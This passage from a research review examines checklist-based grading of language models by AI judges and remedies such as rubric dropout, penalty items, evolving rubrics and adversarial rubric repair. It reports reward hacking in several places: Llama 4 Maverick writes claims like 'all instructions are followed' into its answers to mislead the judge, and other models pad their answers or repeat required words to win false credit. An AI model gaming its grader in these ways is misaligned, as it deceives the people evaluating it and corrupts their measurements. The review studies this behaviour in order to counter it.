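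However, the stronger grader used the same checklist, so it could catch items that the judge had wrongly credited but not a loss of brevity or relevance that the checklist didn't cover. A test of selection also needs a comparison without the checklist. In the medical training run described earlier, such a comparison reversed the verdict.

Picking one good draft from many is also harder than comparing two. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were less accurate at picking a verified answer from among four to seven flawed alternatives than in pairwise comparisons. This is partly because each added alternative is another chance to err. A judge with a 90% chance of ranking the good answer above each flawed one would rank it above all seven only 48% of the time, if its errors were independent.

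Zhang and colleagues also tested revision with most of the checklist hidden. A judge that could see the checklist chose one to three of eight general hints, such as checking the facts or covering every part of the question. In a separate call without the checklist, the judge turned the hints into specific feedback. One revision raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. A writer can therefore benefit without seeing the checklist items, though the study did not compare this feedback with feedback that quoted the items or feedback written without any checklist.

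Beam search, in which the judge repeatedly picks the most promising partial answers for the model to continue, was less reliable. It lowered Llama's science score from 55.1 for a single ordinary answer to between 40.5 and 54.8. On medical questions, however, beam search with the largest budget raised Llama's score from 52.2 to as much as 66.0. A checklist for finished answers may be a poor guide to partial ones, because an opening paragraph can leave several items unmet and still lead to a good answer.

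These studies show that searches guided by anchors can improve answers and can also exploit a judge. None of them runs the same search with both an anchored and an unanchored judge, so they don't measure how much the anchor changes either effect.

### What probably carries over from training

The studies don't test which results from training also hold for search, so the following is inference. Incomplete checklists should cause problems in both. If most items give credit for including something, selection will tend to favor drafts that cover more, and a reflector given the missed items will probably add instructions to cover them. *Beyond the Answer* found that GEPA's final prompts were often about twice as long as the first ones. This is consistent with adding an instruction for each failure, but it doesn't show that the answers became longer or worse.

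Selecting among drafts should do less damage than training. One medical training run made answers nearly three times as long. Choosing among 16 drafts couldn't do that unless the model already wrote some answers that long. A new prompt that asks for complete coverage could lengthen answers that much immediately.

Slow drift over hundreds of updates, such as the rise in false credit during reinforcement learning, may matter less in prompt search. Wahi reports about five rounds per search, which leaves little time for small changes to build up. But rare behaviors don't have to appear by chance. If a comment praises an answer for its confident tone, the reflector can make a confident tone a rule in the next prompt.

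## Trials of altered checklists and references

Some remedies are meant to reduce false credit, and others to fill gaps in the checklist or make a reference fit more kinds of good answers. Most of the results below are based on grading by language models.

### Ignoring random items

A model can learn to exploit a checklist that stays fixed during training. For example, if a judge accepts any answer that opens with a bulleted summary as "well organized", a model that learns this trick earns the credit at every training step, on every prompt with a similar item. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of exploitation overfitting. As a simple remedy, *Rubric Dropout* tests ignoring a random share of each checklist's items at every step and computing the score from the rest, always keeping at least three.

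Before applying the remedy, the team measured the problem. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on medical prompts and, separately, on science prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a check, graded the model's answers to questions outside the training data. The medical questions came from HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, and the science questions came from ResearchQA, a test of scholarly question answering. The checklists for these questions shared no items with those used in training.

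In the medical run, the check judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In the science run, the check judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

### Why all answers to a prompt share the same items

For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, and the training algorithm compares them with each other. It reinforces answer $i$ according to

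$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 scores. The comparison is fair only if every score uses the same items. On the Moon checklist, the plain answer scores 5/6 if the judge ignores the item about the changing share, but 1 if it ignores the item about the Moon's position. Two identical copies could therefore get different scores, and training would favor one of them for no reason. The team avoids this by making one random selection per prompt at each step and using it for all 16 answers.

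On average, the random selection scales every answer's lead over its group by the same factor, which doesn't affect training. What it adds is noise. Let $w_k$ be the weight of item $k$, and let $\delta_{k,i}$ be answer $i$'s verdict on that item minus the group's average verdict. If the selection leaves out each item independently with probability $f$, the variance of the answer's lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

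Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single item and the other through four items worth 1 point each. With $f = 0.5$, both have an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. An answer that wins one heavily weighted item, whether through a trick or an honest improvement, therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broadly better answer. The team presents this argument only as motivation.

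### Why near-duplicates must go together

If three items state the same requirement and the selection leaves out each with probability 0.5, it leaves out all three only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one copy still rewards the behavior. Block dropout, a variant of the method, groups items with similar wording before training and leaves out whole groups, so the requirement disappears about half the time.

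Such repetition is easy to find in the training data. One question asks at what age children commonly get a certain elbow injury. Its checklist has one item for noting that the injury becomes rare after age five, another for explaining the decline after that age, and a third for a section titled "Upper Age Limit" that repeats the point.

Another item on that list requires each of two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice. An answer can meet it just by repeating the words, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Leaving the item out half the time weakens the incentive to repeat them but doesn't correct the item.

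### How much dropout helped

In this table, the late score is the check judge's average from step 400 to step 600, and the peak is its highest score at any point in the first 600 steps:

| Model | Share of items ignored | Medical peak | Medical late score | Science peak | Science late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 8B | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
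| 8B | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | none | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 4B | about 30% | 28.0 | 23.9 | 62.6 | 47.0 |
| 4B | about 50% | 28.8 | 26.2 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | none | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| 1.7B | about 30% | 20.1 | 18.0 | 53.6 | 36.8 |
| 1.7B | about 50% | 19.8 | 16.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

In science, dropout raised the late score in all six comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.0 points. The medical gains ranged from 0 to 3.0 points and are much less certain, because nearly every figure comes from a single run. The team repeated one medical setting, the 4B model with half the items ignored. The late score was 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, about the same as the 23.2 without dropout. That 3.1-point difference between runs is larger than either medical gain for the 8B model.

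The results for other shares of ignored items also suggest some noise. The 8B medical model's late scores were 28.7 with 20% of items ignored, 29.2 with 30%, 28.5 with 40%, 30.1 with 50% and 27.7 with 60%. The team's explanation for the low score at 60% is that the remaining items no longer covered every aspect of quality.

Dropout slowed the decline without ending it. With half the items ignored, the 8B science model lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. When the team extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the training prompts, the dropout models stayed ahead.

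Dropout, which ignores half the items during training, mainly reduces false credit. At step 600, GPT-4o mini credited close to 90% of the science items with or without dropout, but the share of all science items that it credited falsely fell from 43.4% to 34.7% with dropout. In medicine, the share fell from 41.5% to 37.9%. Items that required a comparison improved much more than those that required an example, so the gain wasn't limited to easy items.

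Dropout can't add a requirement that the checklist lacks. It also leaves the balance between presence and absence items unchanged on average, so the incentive to favor coverage over brevity remains. The team didn't have the check judge compare answers without a checklist, which is the test that reversed the verdict on the medical model described earlier.

Block dropout's late scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout's for all three model sizes in both subjects. The 2.8-point lead, for the 4B medical model, comes from the later of two runs of each method. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout led by 1.1 points. The team also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to items on which answers to the same prompt differ. Its late medical score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training, perhaps because it gave more weight to items the model was learning to exploit.

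### Stopping at the peak instead

A developer could also train on the full checklist and keep the checkpoint that the check judge scored highest. For the 8B model, this would have given 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, higher than the late scores with half the items ignored (30.1 and 57.4). The team didn't test this as a separate remedy, but its results allow the comparison.

Combining the two remedies would have given 31.5 and 69.8. The extra 0.3 and 2.3 points are a better estimate of what dropout adds for a developer who knows when to stop. These peaks are probably a little too high, because each is the best of about 30 noisy measurements. A fairer trial would choose the stopping point on one set of questions and report the score on another.

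To stop at the peak, a developer needs periodic grading by a check judge or some other warning sign. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini. Dropout needs no extra grading, so it is most useful when a developer can't measure the peak or has to train past it.

### Penalties for tricks already seen

Developers who have seen a model use a particular trick can add a checklist item against it. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, describe early runs training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. The model inserted claims like "all instructions are followed" into its answers, which misled the judge into giving high rewards. This self-praise emerged without an added bonus for it, whereas Wang and colleagues later rewarded self-praise on purpose.

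The team added two items to every checklist. One requires that the answer contain no artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other that its last sentence not be cut off. The model earned a reward of 1 if its answer met every item and 0 otherwise, so failing either new item cancelled the whole reward. Under a weighted sum, the model would have lost only that item's share. The new items fill a gap in the checklist, but their purpose is to prevent false credit on the other items.

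He and colleagues report that the new items solved the problem, but their evidence is qualitative. In the published example, a teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The model trained without the new items adds a note after most jokes on how they meet the requirements, then repeatedly rewrites the set. The model trained with them writes five jokes, much like the other model's, and stops.

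No measurement isolates the effect of the new items. The whole method raised the score on AdvancedIF, the team's own test, from 51.4 to 58.1, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. But the method also included a training judge that the team had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Fine-tuning raised that judge's agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 (F1). The score on IFEval rose only from 89.9 to 90.0, though it had little room to improve.

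Another comparison suggests that the all-or-nothing reward also helped. A model rewarded for the share of items it met scored only 53.6 on AdvancedIF. But an answer succeeds on AdvancedIF only if it meets every item, so the test favors a model trained under the same rule.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats repetitive text and language inconsistency as critical violations and handles them separately from ordinary items. It uses programs to check items where possible and shows the judge only the material it needs for each item. These measures target false credit more generally than a penalty item, which covers only a trick that somebody has noticed. For example, a model penalized for praising itself could still learn to sound more certain.

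Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, used checklists as rewards on a much larger scale. Bessi's (2025) summary, which has the same title, reports more than 10,000 rubrics, about 5,000 training examples and a gain of 5.2 points on humanities-focused tests. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared the released model, Rubicon-Preview, with the model it was trained from. Rubicon-Preview did better on several open-ended tests, especially a newer version of Arena-Hard, but worse on IFEval and IFBench.

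Language models grade Arena-Hard, while programs check the other two benchmarks. The split in results could mean that part of the gain came from habits that judge models score highly. It could also mean that training for open-ended writing made the model worse at meeting strict requirements. The comparison comes from a paper that proposes a competing method, and it doesn't test penalty items separately.

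### Items added or rewritten during training

A checklist that suits a model at the start of training can become outdated as the model's answers change. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore adds items during training, using the language model o3-mini to compare pairs of answers and write new items based on their differences. If two answers about the Moon meet the same four items but only one gives a false length for the orbit, the comparison could produce an item about that error.

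The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general and expert prompts. Versions trained with checklist items added during training did better on test prompts than versions trained with fixed human-written checklists or a judge's rating on a plain scale. The test checklists stayed the same and contained none of the added items, so the gain can't come from testing the model on those items. But a language model applied the test checklists, and any important quality they left out would have gone unmeasured.

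*DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving checklists to train research assistants that search the web and must support every non-trivial claim with a retrieved passage. For such tasks, a checklist written in advance could easily omit a relevant source, which is a good reason to update it.

Changing the items makes progress harder to measure, because a higher score can come from better answers or easier items. *AMARIS* (2026) addresses this by keeping a permanent set of items alongside an adaptive set. Under its instructions, the list should be small and non-repetitive, and should not change drastically while training is going well. The instructions also include keeping a record of lessons, for example that an item rewarding wit had encouraged sarcasm. A developer can track scores on the permanent items throughout training, although an optimizer can learn to exploit those too.

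### Repairing the checklist before training

Updates based on a model's answers can fix only weaknesses that those answers have already exposed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for weaknesses before training. Their system, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

1. An attacker writes an answer meant to meet every item and still fail the task badly.
2. A grader scores it. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
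3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the checklist, decides whether the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repairer revises the checklist, and the grader must now give the same answer a lower score.
5. A reviewer checks that the new items catch the flaw and that the sound ones survive.

The process ends after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one published example, the checklist for a question about the capital of France requires only that the answer name Paris. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until a repair adds an item about the location.

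The team tested the checklists on nine sets of answer pairs where the better answer was known. Checklists written directly from the question identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for repaired checklists and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*, which revises checklists using strong answers.

Both main parts of the attack seem to matter. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate flaws. The repaired checklists were hardly longer than the originals (in one group of tests, the average rose from 4.36 items to 4.66), so the gain came mainly from better items.

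Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 real user requests, with GPT-4.1 mini as the training judge. GPT-4.1 graded the results:

| Model | Checklist used in training | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | none (starting model) | 15.6 | 26.6 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | unrepaired | 18.2 | 28.1 | 25.4 |
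| Qwen2.5-3B | repaired | 24.3 | 29.2 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none (starting model) | 28.9 | 53.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | unrepaired | 30.2 | 54.1 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | repaired | 33.6 | 56.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | none (starting model) | 40.0 | 72.0 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | unrepaired | 41.7 | 72.5 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | repaired | 42.4 | 75.6 | 37.9 |

The repaired checklists gave better results than the unrepaired ones in all nine comparisons. The HealthBench-Hard gains are the most convincing because physicians wrote those items and the training requests weren't limited to health. Scores for communication also rose in all three models, so the repairs don't seem to have increased coverage by reducing clarity.

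However, these results cover only finished models. No check judge scored the models during training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repairs reduced false credit or delayed a decline. Yang and colleagues describe their evidence on exploitation as indirect. The attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer also ran on the same language model, so all four could miss the same weakness.

Each checklist takes several rounds of model calls to produce, but developers run these only once, before training. For more than half of the checklists, the process ended before the seventh round because they had stopped changing. They may have been sound by then, or the attacker may have been unable to find their remaining faults.

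### References adapted to the answer

A fixed reference can lead a judge to penalize a good answer that takes a different approach. *RevisEval* (2024) avoids this by having a language model revise the answer and giving the judge the revised version as the reference. For the ball-and-lamp explanation of the Moon's phases, the reviser could keep the ball and lamp and correct only the mistakes. The judge would then have little reason to prefer the textbook version.

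In other ways, adaptation probably weakens the reference as a fixed standard. An ordinary reference for the Moon question gives the correct cause whatever answer is being judged. With *RevisEval*, the reviser has to detect that the fluent wrong answer gives the Earth's shadow as the cause. If it improves the prose but leaves the mistake, the reference will contain it too, and the judge will find a close match. Krumdick and colleagues found a similar danger when GPT-4o used its own wrong answers as references.

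Using a separate reference for each answer also makes scores harder to compare. An excellent answer that needs one small correction could score the same as a mediocre one that the reviser barely changes. *Rubric Dropout* avoids the corresponding problem with checklists by using the same items for every answer to a prompt. A model trained against adapted references might also learn to write text that the reviser tends to leave alone, even if the text isn't good. Keeping a fixed reference for the facts and adapting only the approach and style could reduce these risks, but the reviser would still have to separate the facts from the approach and style correctly.

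Several fixed references give the judge a standard that stays the same whatever the model writes. Extra references helped only slightly in the test by Shi and colleagues described earlier. The judges in that test compared existing answers, so the result doesn't show whether several references are harder than one for a model to exploit during training.
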